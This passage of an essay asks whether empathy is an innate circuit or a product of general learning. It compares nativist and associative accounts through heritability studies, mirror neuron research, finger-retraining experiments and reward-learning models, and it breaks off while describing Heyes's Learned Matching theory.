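# Is empathy an innate circuit or a product of general learning?

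## Which part of empathy, and what would make it innate

Empathy is the capacity to respond to what another individual feels, whether by sharing the feeling, understanding it or caring about it. People have it, and at least some of its components appear in apes, dogs, birds and rodents. Researchers disagree about where it comes from. Some think evolution produced brain mechanisms specifically for empathy, because animals that respond to distress in their young and their companions leave more descendants. Others think no part of the brain evolved for empathy, and that an animal that learns by general rules and lives among others like itself comes to share their feelings anyway. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "empathy" and "innate" each have several meanings.

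### One response, three parts

Suppose a four-year-old sees a friend trip and land on gravel. She winces, she can tell that his knee hurts and perhaps that he is embarrassed, and she goes over to help him up. Most adults would call all of this empathy, but these are three different responses, and each could have its own origin.

The wince is *emotional contagion*, an automatic response in which perceiving another's emotion produces a similar emotion in the observer. A friend's fall could amuse or bore a child, but contagion requires that his distress produce distress in her. Whatever links the perceived emotion to a similar one in the observer is the *matching mechanism*. The Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Empathy is not in our genes*, defines empathy itself by this match, so I am empathizing if your sadness makes me sad but not if it pleases me.

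Knowing that the knee hurts requires *mentalizing*, which is working out what another individual thinks, wants or feels, whether or not one cares. *The Nature of Empathy*, by Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, describes two ways of doing it. The child can infer that her friend is in pain from what she knows about people and gravel, or she can imagine falling herself and attribute the feeling to her friend.

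Going over to help is a sign of *prosocial motivation*, a desire for another's welfare that is strong enough to act on, but she might just want a teacher's praise.

Researchers today divide the subject along much the same lines. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* separates emotional arousal, perspective-taking and a concern that drives prosocial behavior. The meaning of "empathy" still varies between writers, so the names of the parts are safer to use. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* reserves "empathy" for cases where the observer knows that the feeling started in someone else, and calls the rest contagion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, uses the word in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) only for the warm, prosocial kind.

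The standard reason not to treat the parts of empathy as stages of a single process, with one explanation for them all, is that a torturer may be an excellent mentalizer. Byrnes points out that nobody considers a torturer empathetic for being skilled at imagining a victim's state of mind and using that skill to hurt the victim more. *Dark Empaths and Intimate Partner Violence* likewise treats the ability to read emotions as a neutral capacity that serves kind or exploitative ends depending on the motive.

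Schadenfreude, pleasure at another's misfortune, lacks a different part of empathy. Someone who enjoys a rival's humiliation has read the rival correctly and feels something because of it, but the feeling does not match the rival's. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a mild version in strategy games, where they make a last-minute comeback, picture the opponent's dismay and chuckle. So accurately simulating a feeling is not enough to produce the same feeling in oneself. A theory of contagion has to explain why distress so often causes distress rather than glee or indifference.

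More contagion can even go with less helping. Spaulding and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Nancy Eisenberg's group showed adults and schoolchildren a video about a woman and her two children, injured in a car accident. The group recorded the viewers' faces and heart rates, then gave them a chance to help the family. Adults whose faces showed sympathy were more likely to help, while children whose faces showed distress of their own were less likely to. Similarly, a child who is upset enough by another child's fall may go to find her own mother instead of helping. People can also feel concern without contagion, as when a paramedic who stopped wincing years ago still wants very much for the patient to live.

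Explaining where one part of empathy comes from doesn't explain the others. Proof that people evolved to wince at someone else's pain would not explain why a child crosses the playground to comfort someone who is hurt.

### Three senses of "innate"

"Innate" is, if anything, harder to define than "empathy." Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined 26 candidate definitions and found problems with all of them. People still switch between meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports survey experiments about birdsong, in which people tended to call a song innate if the environment could not alter it, if the whole species shared it, or, less strongly, if it served a purpose, and any one of these was enough. Scientists answered much as laypeople did, though few were sampled. Three senses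 of "innate" matter for empathy.

The easiest sense of "innate" to check is *present at birth*, but it is also the least informative. Much sexual and parental behavior appears only in adulthood, and few people would call it acquired for that reason. Animals also learn before they are born. Mameli and Bateson recount that mallard ducklings recognize the adult mallard call better if they heard their own calls while still in the egg, even though the two calls differ in many ways. A duckling that responds to its mother on its first day has already had some relevant experience.

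A stronger sense of "innate" is *reliably built by genes across normal environments*. Human limbs are the usual example. The drug thalidomide disrupts their growth in the womb, but ordinary variation in pregnancy does not, because development has evolved buffering against it, which biologists call canalization. However, learning can be just as reliable when every environment provides the same experience. All children come to believe that water exists as a liquid, and only a very strange upbringing would prevent it, yet they learn it from water. Universality alone therefore cannot show that genes built a trait. This matters for empathy because nearly every infant hears its own crying while distressed, and Heyes cites evidence that caregivers often imitate infants' expressions. An association learned this way could be close to universal without any gene for it.

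In the most ambitious sense, *selected for a social function*, a trait is innate if natural selection favored it because of something it does between individuals, such as getting a parent to respond to a crying infant. Such a trait can still be learned. Ospreys share the skill of snatching live fish from the water with their talons, but each bird acquires it through long practice. Mameli and Bateson argue that the skill can be a Darwinian adaptation if selection favored genes that led ospreys to learn it. Shea (2012), in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, calls the inference that an adaptation is innate, and therefore unlearned, highly unreliable for human psychology.

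A better question, drawn from Shea's own example of a hummingbird, is whether selection or experience made a trait fit its environment. Male purple-throated caribs grow bills that fit one species of flower, and females grow longer, curved bills that fit another. Contact with the flower doesn't shape the bill as the bird develops, so the fit must come from the history of selection. An osprey's aim, by contrast, fits moving fish largely because the osprey has practiced. In the child's case, the question is whether selection or experience made her distress fit her friend's.

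A *dedicated mechanism* meets both of the stronger standards because genes specify it and selection favored it for its social function. *General learning* follows the same rules for social and non-social material. Those rules are presumably innate too, so everyone in this debate agrees that the newborn brain contributes something. They disagree about how much of the social part is already there.

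### Heritable, localized and still learned

Two kinds of finding often pass for evidence of a dedicated mechanism and are much weaker than they look.

One is heritability. In its broad form it is a ratio,

H² = (variance due to genetic differences) ÷ (total variance in the trait),

for a particular population at a particular time. It concerns differences between people, and says very little about how any one person came to have the trait. Having two legs shows the problem. If the only people in a population with fewer than two legs lost them in accidents, genetic differences explain none of the variation and the heritability of two-leggedness is zero, although few traits depend more obviously on genes.

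It is also a mistake to assume that a highly heritable skill must be innate. Children have to learn to read. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a brain system devoted to written words to have evolved, as Ventura (2014) notes in *Let's face it*. Yet *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* cites a meta-analysis of 49 twin studies that put the average heritability of skills such as decoding and reading comprehension at 62–68%. The twin study *The Genetic Architecture of Oral Language, Reading Fluency, and Reading Comprehension* found an average heritability of 69% for reading fluency between the ages of 7 and 16.

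Two studies support the conclusion that genes contribute to differences in empathy. *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (2020), a meta-analysis of twin studies, estimated heritability at 48.3% for sharing others' emotions and 26.9% for understanding them. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, which used DNA and questionnaire answers from 46,861 people, estimated it at 11%, and no single genetic variant reached statistical significance. The studies used different methods and measures, so their estimates can differ without contradicting each other.

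Neither shows that anyone inherits a matching mechanism. Heyes objects that the twin studies lump emotional contagion together with understanding and with deliberate appraisal of the other's situation. People might inherit sociability, skill at telling emotions apart, or control over their own feelings. Any of these could raise an empathy score, but none explains why one person's distress produces distress in another rather than pleasure.

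The other finding is localization in the brain, but a capacity can have its own patch of cortex without evolution having put it there. Reading is again the example. All literate adults have a region specialized for strings of letters, the visual word form area. To track changes in the visual cortex, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before they entered school and continuing through the first year. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* treats literacy as the model case of new expertise producing specialized circuits.

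The word area does appear in a consistent position, however, which Ventura explains by that tissue's existing strengths, including its bias toward the center of gaze and its direct connections to language areas. So a region can be innately suited to a job without having evolved for it. The same could be true of the regions that respond to other people's pain.

Hearing that emotions have their own brain regions can make people more likely to think those emotions are innate. Berent, Barrett and Platt (2020), in *Essentialist Biases in Reasoning About Emotions*, told one group of adults that brain scans had tied each of 20 emotions to its own region, and told another group that scans had found no such regions. Both groups then judged how likely it was that hunter-gatherers with no Western contact would match faces to emotional stories as Americans do, an indirect measure of belief in innateness.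 On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.77 in the group told about brain regions and 4.27 in the other. The difference was small, but the information about the scans gave people no good reason to change their judgments.

### The brain areas and the learning terms

Four brain areas come up repeatedly in the evidence. The *anterior insula*, the front part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, has a role in bodily feelings such as disgust. The *anterior cingulate cortex*, on the inner surface of each hemisphere toward the front, has a role in the unpleasantness of pain. Heyes and many others group these two areas because both respond when a person has an emotion and when that person sees someone else having it. The *amygdala*, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, helps an animal learn which sights and sounds predict danger or reward. The *hypothalamus*, at the base of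 the brain, regulates drives such as hunger and thirst, and genes specify much of its wiring.

The remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward and punishment. A *primary reward* is a reward or punishment signal set by innate circuitry, such as the badness of pain or the goodness of food when hungry. An animal that reacted only to primary rewards would always react too late, so it also needs a *learned reward model*, which predicts how rewarding a represented situation will be. Byrnes calls roughly the same thing a "valence guess".

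The model improves through *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted. In the simplest version, if V is the prediction, r the reward that arrives and α a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

δ = r − V, and V becomes V + αδ.

Suppose a child has never fallen on gravel and expects nothing in particular from running on it, so her prediction is V = 0. She falls, and the pain counts as r = −10. The error is −10, and with α = 0.3 her prediction drops to −3. After a second fall, the error is −7 and the prediction drops to −5.1. Soon the thought of tripping there is unpleasant by itself.

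A useful reward model also has to generalize, because no animal can try out every situation. The child can expect a fall on cobblestones to hurt without having fallen on them. *Spillover* is generalization across persons, in which a value learned from one's own experience is applied to another's similar experience. Her friend's fall looks much like her own falls, so some of their negative value may carry over to it. That value may not last, because her knee does not hurt when he lands, and the prediction error then pushes the value back toward zero.

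### Four positions

Stephanie Preston and the primatologist Frans de Waal hold that perceiving another's state automatically activates one's own representation of that state and the bodily response that goes with it. Heyes treats this perception-action model as the leading nativist account. But Preston and de Waal also hold that experience helps tune the response, and that the response comes from a general link between perceiving and acting that is useful for many purposes, so their account is less nativist than the label suggests. Heyes's alternative, Learned Matching, holds that general associative learning creates the links between others' emotional signals and one's own emotions.

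Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose 2023 essay Byrnes quotes at length, proposes that empathy arises by default when a learned reward model generalizes from self to other. Byrnes answers that ordinary learning would soon correct this generalization, and that lasting concern needs an innate drive that detects feelings the brain has learned to represent.

Preston and de Waal disagree with Heyes mostly about where matching comes from, while Millidge and Byrnes disagree mostly about where lasting motivation comes from. These are separate questions, so someone could accept both Heyes's view that the wince is learned and Byrnes's view that the drive to care is innate.

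| Position | What is innate | What learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-action model (Preston and de Waal) | The automatic link from perceiving an emotion to having a similar one | Tuning of the link through experience |
| Learned Matching (Heyes) | Emotions and general associative learning, with no known bias toward matching | The matching links themselves |
| Generalization of a learned reward model (Millidge) | Primary rewards for oneself and general learning algorithms; evolution may later strengthen or restrict the resulting empathy | A value for others' states, by spillover from one's own |
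| Innate drive that reads learned feelings (Byrnes) | A circuit that turns another's apparent feelings into primary reward or punishment for oneself | The concepts and feelings that the circuit reads |

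## Mirror neurons and how they get their matching property

The best-known candidates for a matching mechanism are *mirror neurons*, cells that respond both when an animal does or feels something and when it perceives another doing or feeling it. Most research on them concerns hand and mouth movements, which are very different from empathy. But movements make it easier to study where matching comes from, because experimenters can teach people a new pairing in an afternoon and see whether the match changes.

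### The cells in monkeys and people

In the early 1990s, neuroscientists at the University of Parma were recording from area F5 of the macaque brain, a part of the premotor cortex involved in hand and mouth movements. They already knew that cells there fired when a monkey grasped food. They found that some of those cells also fired when the monkey watched an experimenter grasp it. *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) described 532 F5 cells from two monkeys. Ninety-two of them, about 17%, responded both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched one.

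The matches were often loose. In 92% of the mirror neurons, the seen and performed actions that excited the cell were clearly related, but only about 30% matched strictly, down to the type of grip. A strictly matching cell might fire when the monkey pinched food between thumb and index finger and when it saw someone else do the same, but not when it saw a whole-hand grab. A broadly matching cell might fire when the monkey pinched food and when it saw any of several kinds of grasp. Some cells fire for actions that do not match at all, such as when the monkey sees someone put food down and when the monkey picks it up. Researchers often count these as mirror neurons anyway and call them "logically related".

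Gallese and colleagues also tested gestures with emotional meaning, including threatening the monkeys and showing them unpleasant objects. These gestures did not excite the mirror neurons.

In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues described mirror neurons in the monkey inferior parietal lobule. Some fired when the monkey grasped food to eat it, or saw someone else do so, but not when the food was going into a container. Many researchers took this as a sign that the cells help a monkey infer others' intentions. Heyes (2010), in *Where do mirror neurons come from?*, noted that a container was in view on every placing trial and on no eating trial, so the cells could have responded to whether a container was near the hand rather than to intention.

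Researchers have since relaxed the criteria for mirror neurons. Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, a review from Parma, that newer large-scale recordings would have found far fewer mirror neurons under the original criteria. They add that matching is mostly a property of populations of cells, and that individual cells seldom show it cleanly.

The evidence in people is mostly indirect, because researchers can record single cells only in patients who have electrodes in their brains. Roy Mukamel and colleagues published the first such recordings of mirror neurons in 2010, from 21 patients, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA researchers make first direct recording of mirror neurons in human brain*. The team recorded 1,177 cells in the medial frontal and temporal cortex while the patients performed or watched grasping movements and facial expressions.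 A significant proportion of the cells in the supplementary motor area and around the hippocampus responded both when patients performed an action and when they watched it, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Mirror neurons reemerge*. Some of these cells became more active when the patient acted and less active when the patient watched. Mukamel suspects that the drop keeps people from automatically copying what they see.

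In *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity in two people with tetraplegia as they either intended to lift, slide or rotate something or watched a hand do it. In the motor cortex, 45.3% of the recorded units (single cells or small clusters) responded during intention and only 11.4% during watching. In the superior parietal lobule, near the top of the brain, the figures were 46.0% and 26.2%, and many units there were tuned to the same action in both conditions. When participants intended one action while watching a different one, the parietal units represented the watched action only if it mattered to the task. Mirroring was therefore not automatic even in a region that encodes intended and watched actions in a similar way, whereas emotional contagion is automatic by definition.

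### From matching movements to sharing feelings

As Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Mirror neurons*, recount, enthusiasts called these "cells that read minds" and "the neurons that shaped civilization", and researchers invoked them to explain empathy, language, autism and even cigarette addiction. The argument from grasping cells to empathy needs at least four premises:

1. Monkeys and people have cells that respond both to doing an action and to seeing it done.
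2. The activity of these cells helps an observer understand what another individual is doing.
3. Other cells match feelings in the way that these match movements.
4. When such cells respond to another's distress, the observer comes to feel distress.

There is little doubt that mirror neurons exist. Caroline Catmur, a psychologist who has worked with Heyes on the subject for years, recalled in BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* a backlash when people denied that they existed, but the recordings have held up.

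Whether mirror neurons help people understand an action depends on what "understand" means. Telling a pinch from a grab is much easier than knowing why someone has raised a hand. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, note that the person could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. Heyes and Catmur (2021), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed ten years of brain-imaging, brain-stimulation and patient studies. They concluded that brain areas with mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing, such as distinguishing types of grip, but not to inferring intentions.

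In 2014, John Michael and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt people's premotor cortex, then showed them videos of hand and mouth actions. One task was to pick out the action they had seen. A harder task also required matching the action to its object, and the hardest required choosing an object that suited the context. Disrupting the hand area impaired performance on hand actions, and disrupting the mouth area impaired performance on mouth actions, but the impairment was about equal across the three tasks. Michael's group presented this as evidence that the premotor cortex helps people understand actions. Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, replied that if the area helped people work out goals, performance should have dropped more on the harder tasks. Her reading seems right, since all three tasks required seeing the action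 properly.

However, Jean-François Patri and colleagues reported in 2020 that briefly disrupting the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at attributing intentions to actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites their work for the view that hand movements carry some information about intention. That information would help an observer tell the taxi case from the wasp case if people raise their hands differently in the two.

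The case that mirror neurons contribute to imitation is stronger. Heyes and Catmur found good evidence that mirror-neuron areas play a causal role in copying the way a body moves. They found no good evidence for the "broken mirror" theory, which attributes the social difficulties of autistic people to faulty mirror neurons. In *Continuing to look in the mirror*, Yates and Hobson (2020) also judged the support for that theory insufficient. Many studies had inferred mirror activity from mu suppression, a weakening of a brain rhythm measured with electrodes on the scalp. In *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity*, Hobson and Bishop (2017) concluded that this work had largely failed to produce robust evidence that the mirror system plays a role in language, social processes or autism.

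All of these conclusions are about brain areas more than individual cells. In *A new approach to mirror neurons* (2013), Heyes estimates from the monkey data that fewer than 20% of the neurons in the classic mirror neuron areas are mirror neurons, so damage or stimulation there also affects many other cells.

Recordings of cells that respond to grasping cannot show that the brain matches feelings in the same way. The facial expressions in Mukamel's study come closest to testing this, but a patient who smiles on request need not be happy, so a cell that responds to both making and seeing a smile may match only the movement. More direct evidence about feelings includes cells in rats that respond to another rat's pain.

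The inference from matching cells to felt emotion is even weaker. Bonini and colleagues report that seeing an action often suppresses the premotor cells that control the spinal cord, and that primary motor cortex activity while a monkey watches an action resembles its activity when the monkey holds back a movement. A monkey can evidently represent a grasp without grasping. Similarly, an observer's brain could represent distress without the observer being distressed, as a torturer's presumably does.

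### Two accounts of the match

Even if mirror neurons contribute little to empathy, their origin is a useful test case. If general learning can link the sight of a pinch to the motor command for pinching, it might also link the sight of a wince to the feeling of pain.

The *adaptation account* holds that natural selection favored the matching itself. Some ancestors of today's monkeys and humans had a stronger genetic tendency to develop mirror neurons. Seeing an action activated their own motor plan for it, and since they knew how that plan usually turned out, they understood what the other animal was doing. This helped them leave more descendants, so the tendency spread. Experience may help the cells mature, but genes are mainly responsible for the match.

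On the *associative account*, which Heyes and her collaborators defend, natural selection produced motor neurons and a general capacity to learn associations, but nothing more specific. The match between seen and performed actions arises because animals often see and do the same action at about the same time. Heyes compares this match to the color of bones. Selection favored calcium because it makes bones strong, not because it is white.

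A by-product can still be useful. Cook and colleagues point out that honeybees can learn to tell human faces apart, though the bee's nervous system certainly did not evolve for that. Evidence that mirror neurons do something valuable is therefore not evidence for the adaptation account, and a learned origin would not mean that they do nothing.

Supporters of the adaptation account argue that mirror neurons look designed for understanding because they respond to the goal of an action. Cook and colleagues counter with evidence from monkey recordings. In one study, 64% of mirror neurons were sensitive to the direction of the grasp and 37.5% to which hand performed it. In another, the responses of 74% depended on the viewpoint. Such details are of little use for working out a monkey's goal. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a system could build a general response out of many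 specific ones.

The logically related cells are harder for the adaptation account to explain. If mirror neurons exist to give the observer the same goal as the actor, a cell that fires both when I see you put food down and when I pick it up does not serve that purpose. Learning explains such a cell easily, because one action often follows the other.

### Learning to match a movement one cannot see

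In the associative account, a baby starts with two sets of cells. Sensory cells in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain, respond to the sight of various actions. Motor cells in the premotor and parietal cortex fire when she performs them. Weak connections run between the two sets, but at first the cell for seeing a pout is not consistently connected more strongly to the cell for pouting than to the cell for sticking out the tongue.

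Now her father pouts back at her. The sensory cell and the motor cell for pouting are active together, which strengthens the connection between them. After enough repetitions, the motor cell becomes a mirror neuron. The sight of his pout excites the sensory cell, which excites the motor cell even if her own lips are still.

Being active together is not enough, however. The seeing and the doing must also predict each other, a requirement that learning theorists call contingency. A simple measure is

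ΔP = P(she sees a pout, given that she pouts) − P(she sees a pout, given that she does not).

If a child's father pouts 60% of the time when she does and 10% of the time when she doesn't, then ΔP = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and she should learn to link the sight of a pout with making one. If he pouts 60% of the time whatever she does, ΔP is zero and she should learn little or nothing, although she sees and performs pouts together just as often. Because learning depends on ΔP, the brain doesn't fill up with links between things that coincided by chance.

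For hands, the baby does not need her father. She can see her own fingers close as she closes them. But without help she never sees her own face, and she sees her whole body only in part and from an odd angle. The associative account therefore requires something outside her to supply the missing view:

- A mirror shows her the movement as she makes it.
- An adult who imitates her does much the same, with the adult's face in place of her own.
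- In dancing, sport and other synchronous activities, she sees other people perform a movement while she performs it too.
- Sounds and words can connect sight and movement indirectly. If she hears the same smack when she smacks her lips and when she watches someone else do it, the sound comes to activate both the sensory cell and the motor cell, which can then become linked.

A baby's environment would have to provide a lot of this experience, and Cook and colleagues argue that it does. Infants spend much of their waking time watching their own hands. In face-to-face play, caregivers imitate them about once a minute on average. When an effect depends closely on an action, infants can learn the connection in a few trials. Monkeys also have mirror neurons for mouth actions, and Heyes suggests that they get the necessary experience when other monkeys and human trainers copy them.

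The same learning explains why some cells match more strictly than others. When a monkey watches its own hand, it repeatedly sees one grip from one angle, which should produce strict matches. During a group meal, it performs one kind of grasp while seeing several other kinds, which should produce broad matches.

Clear evidence of mirror neurons at birth would refute this account, or at least the version in which they get their matching property from visual experience. Reports that newborns copy facial gestures are usually offered as such evidence, though some researchers dispute that these reports show imitation at all.

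Cook and colleagues also cite two studies of differences between children. In one, infants who were better at learning associations at one month were better imitators eight months later. In the other, of two-year-old twins, differences in imitation came mostly from the environment. The twin result is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a universal, innate matching mechanism could have low heritability, just as having two legs does.

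### Retraining the mirror

If experience created the match, different experience should be able to reverse it. Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested this in 2007 using magnetic pulses over the motor cortex. A pulse makes muscles twitch, and the response in a muscle is larger if the person is watching a movement that uses it. Before training, the response in the index finger muscle was larger when people watched an index finger move than when they watched a little finger move, and the little finger muscle showed the opposite pattern.

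The participants then spent about 90 minutes moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Afterwards the pattern had reversed, and the sight of a moving index finger now produced the larger response in the muscle of the little finger.

Catmur and colleagues followed this in 2008 with a brain-imaging study. One group practiced lifting a hand when they saw a hand lift and a foot when they saw a foot lift, while another group practiced responding with the other limb. In the matching group, the researchers identified areas of the premotor and inferior parietal cortex that responded more to the sight of hands than of feet. In the other group, those areas responded more to feet. This reversal suggests that training had changed the regions where mirror neurons are expected, although the scans could not identify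 individual cells.

Training can also create a match with something other than a human body. In another experiment that Cook and colleagues describe, Press and others had people open their hand whenever a robotic pincer opened and close it whenever the pincer closed. Before training, the pincer provoked less involuntary imitation than a human hand did. A day after roughly 50 minutes of training, it provoked as much. Later studies obtained mirror responses to arbitrary colors, shapes and sounds. Training worked only when it was contingent, as the learning theory predicts.

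One objection is that the participants might have been following a remembered rule, such as moving the little finger when they saw an index finger move, through a slower route that leaves the original mirror response intact. Cook and colleagues reply that the reversed effect appears 200 milliseconds after the observed movement begins, which is as early as anyone has detected mirror responses. A rule may guide people during training, but it seems unlikely to explain such a fast response afterwards.

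A more serious problem is that learning can alter traits it did not create. Cook and colleagues argue that if matching were an adaptation, evolution should have protected its development from experience that would disrupt it. But this protection, called canalization, works against ordinary variation, and our ancestors never spent 90 minutes responding to cues with the wrong finger. Their argument has some force, because ordinary life does contain plenty of mismatched experience, such as one person letting go of an object as another takes hold. Still, the experiments prove only that general learning can produce and reverse mirror responses in adults, not that it produced the original ones.

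It is also odd, on the associative account, that an hour and a half of training could undo decades of matching experience. Training probably adds a second association without erasing the first, as conditioning does in rats. In an experiment by Peck and Bouton, rats learned to expect a shock after a tone in one chamber and food after the same tone in another. When they returned to the first chamber, the tone made them freeze again. If context can bring back an old learned link, it could presumably bring back an innate one too.

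Gregory Hickok, a critic of the mirror neuron literature, drew a different conclusion from the finger experiment. He argued that the participants presumably did not start mistaking index fingers for little fingers, so mirror neurons cannot be what people use to understand actions. Press, Heyes and Kilner objected that this premise was an assumption, which nobody had tested as of 2010.

### Dancers and pliers

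In a less controlled natural experiment in 2005, Beatriz Calvo-Merino and colleagues scanned ballet dancers and experts in capoeira, a Brazilian martial art, as they watched videos of both. Premotor and parietal areas responded more strongly to the style the viewer practiced. The dancers might have been more used to seeing their own style, so in 2006 the team compared male and female ballet dancers watching moves that only one sex performs. Men and women who train together see both sets of moves, but the response was still stronger for the moves they performed themselves.

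This is evidence that performing actions plays a role, as well as seeing them. It is only weak evidence for any one account of the cells' origin, because defenders of the adaptation account also accept that practice can sharpen the cells' responses. The laboratory training is more useful because the experimenters controlled what people saw and did, so they could separate the effect of pairing the two from the effects of watching or moving alone.

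Responses to tool use are harder for the adaptation account to explain. In the original recordings, F5 mirror neurons responded weakly or not at all when an experimenter picked up food with pliers. In 2005, Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues reported cells that did respond to such actions, in monkeys that had received food from people using tools. Other researchers have found cells that respond when the monkey tears paper or crumples plastic, and also when it only hears those sounds. Many of these cells respond more to the tool or the sound than to the sight of a hand doing the same thing.

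Monkeys' ancestors never encountered pliers or plastic, so natural selection cannot have directly produced mirror neurons' matching responses to actions involving them. An evolved mechanism might still have generalized to these actions, but learning more easily explains why the response to the artificial version is sometimes stronger. The evidence lacks a controlled study that records single cells in monkeys before and after training; none existed when Cook and colleagues wrote.

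### Learning with an evolved bias

Many researchers now prefer a compromise in which animals learn the match but evolution makes the learning almost inevitable. Marco Del Giudice, Valeria Manera and Christian Keysers proposed in 2009 that infants' fascination with their own moving hands guides the development of mirror neurons. If that fascination evolved because it produces mirror neurons, matching is learned but also selected for a social function, much as an osprey's skill at fishing is an adaptation that develops through practice.

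Cook and colleagues reply that babies have a good reason to watch their hands anyway, which is to learn to control them. They know of no evidence that the habit evolved for a social purpose. Besides, an evolved bias would be most valuable if infants linked any two events that happened together, because they would then learn many useless associations. Learning that depends on contingency, meaning how well one event predicts another, already filters out most of these. This is a good argument that infants did not need an evolved bias, but one could still have evolved, because selection can favor a small improvement in something that already works.

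Antonino Casile, Vittorio Caggiano and Ferrari proposed another compromise in 2011. They suggested that monkeys and people learn to match hand movements, which they can see themselves make, but that their mirror neurons for the face need very little experience. This would explain how they match facial movements without seeing their own faces. It also predicts that face matching is harder to retrain than hand matching. Cook and colleagues knew of no direct test, though one of their own studies found that practice improved facial imitation, which does not suggest that faces are special.

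Bonini and colleagues make the strongest recent case for a genetic contribution. They cite research on monkeys with a genetic variant associated with an absence of the medial frontal cells that normally respond to others' actions. The variant does not seem to impair associative learning, so they infer that genes lay down some of the architecture and learning then shapes it. That inference is plausible, but it does little to explain how cells come to match observed actions with performed ones. Cells that respond to others' actions do not necessarily respond to the monkey's own. A gene could also remove such cells by affecting how much attention a monkey pays to its companions, without specifying which observed movement matches which performed one.

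Heyes and Catmur concluded in 2021 that the research had confirmed the importance of general associative learning, as opposed to learning through a special evolved channel. Bonini and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the question was still open, and they doubted that any experiment would settle it conclusively because sensorimotor experience may begin before birth. The new human recordings by Bougou and colleagues do not settle it either, since both participants already had years of sensorimotor experience. The evidence favors Heyes's view of what learning can do, but there is little evidence for or against the idea that evolution assists that learning.

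### Would any good world model have mirror neurons?

Beren Millidge, who holds that empathy arises by default from a learned reward model, sees mirror neurons as roughly what one should expect in any learned model of the world. Grasping a raisin is much the same event whoever does it, because in each case a hand closes and the raisin moves. A brain that learns to predict events can save effort by using one concept of grasping for every actor. Some of the cells that represent the concept will then respond to both one's own grasp and other people's, without any gene for mirroring.

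This idea fits the broadly matching cells and the shared code that Bougou and colleagues found in the parietal cortex. It explains less well why a cell would respond only to a right hand seen from one side, which Heyes's emphasis on particular pairings explains better. A learner with an excellent concept of pouting also has to discover that the movement she feels in her own lips is the one she sees on other faces, so she still needs mirrors, adults who imitate her, or something that serves the same purpose.

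A useful world model must also track whose hand is grasping. In the parietal region that Bougou and colleagues recorded, 35.4% of the responsive units were active for both intended and observed actions, and 50.9% only for intended ones. A brain can therefore use the same concept for its own and other people's actions and still tell them apart. This leaves open how much of the value it attaches to its own experiences will carry over to theirs.

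## The theory that shared emotion is learned by association

If people learn to match the movements they see with the movements they make, they might learn to match feelings in the same way. Heyes proposed this in 2018 under the name Learned Matching. She accepts that people and many other animals catch one another's emotions quickly and involuntarily. But she argues that genes provide the emotions and a general ability to learn associations, while experience creates the links that make one person's distress produce distress in another rather than delight.

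### Catching a feeling and interpreting it

Heyes divides empathy into two systems. The first, *Empathy1*, is automatic. Seeing a wince, hearing a scream or even imagining a needle entering someone's arm triggers a change in the observer's muscles, heart rate or breathing that brings the observer closer to the other person's state. The change is fast, takes little mental effort and depends very little on the observer's intentions. It may be too slight for anyone to notice, including the observer. When Empathy1 works alone, it produces emotional contagion.

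*Empathy2* is controlled appraisal. A man watching a film sees a needle go into a patient's arm, and his heart speeds up. He calms down when he remembers that the patient is an actor. In a hospital, if the patient were his daughter, appraisal might strengthen his reaction and lead him to take her hand. Appraisal can also lead to cruel behavior. It can draw on whether the scene is real, who the other person is, and what happened when the observer acted in similar situations before. It sometimes includes reasoning about the feelings themselves, as when someone realizes that he is anxious because his friend is.

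A person could in principle reason their way into a matching feeling through Empathy2 alone, but Heyes thinks this is rare. Electrodes on the face detect rapid, unintended matching movements when people see happy, angry or frightened expressions. Brain recordings show a response to another's pain after about 140 milliseconds, whether the observer is distracted or thinking about what they see. The brain recordings are weaker evidence than the facial movements, because such a fast response could be alarm or curiosity rather than shared pain.

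### Three sources of matching experience

In Learned Matching, each link connects something the observer can see or hear, such as a sob, to a bodily response that belongs to the same emotion. The links form when a feeling and its outward sign regularly occur together. Heyes describes three situations in which this happens.

The simplest way to learn such an association is *self-stimulation*. A baby who is hungry or in pain hears her own crying at the same moment, so she comes to link the sound of crying with feeling bad. Later, someone else's crying sounds similar enough to bring back some of that feeling. She can learn this alone, and she can learn to link the sight of clenched fists with a feeling in the same way, because she can see her own hands.

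She needs outside help with facial expressions such as pouting. Some of it comes from *synchronous emotion*, in which two or more individuals react to an event in the same way at the same time. When thunder frightens two sisters, each feels fear while looking at the other's frightened face. Animals that live in groups have this experience when a predator appears.

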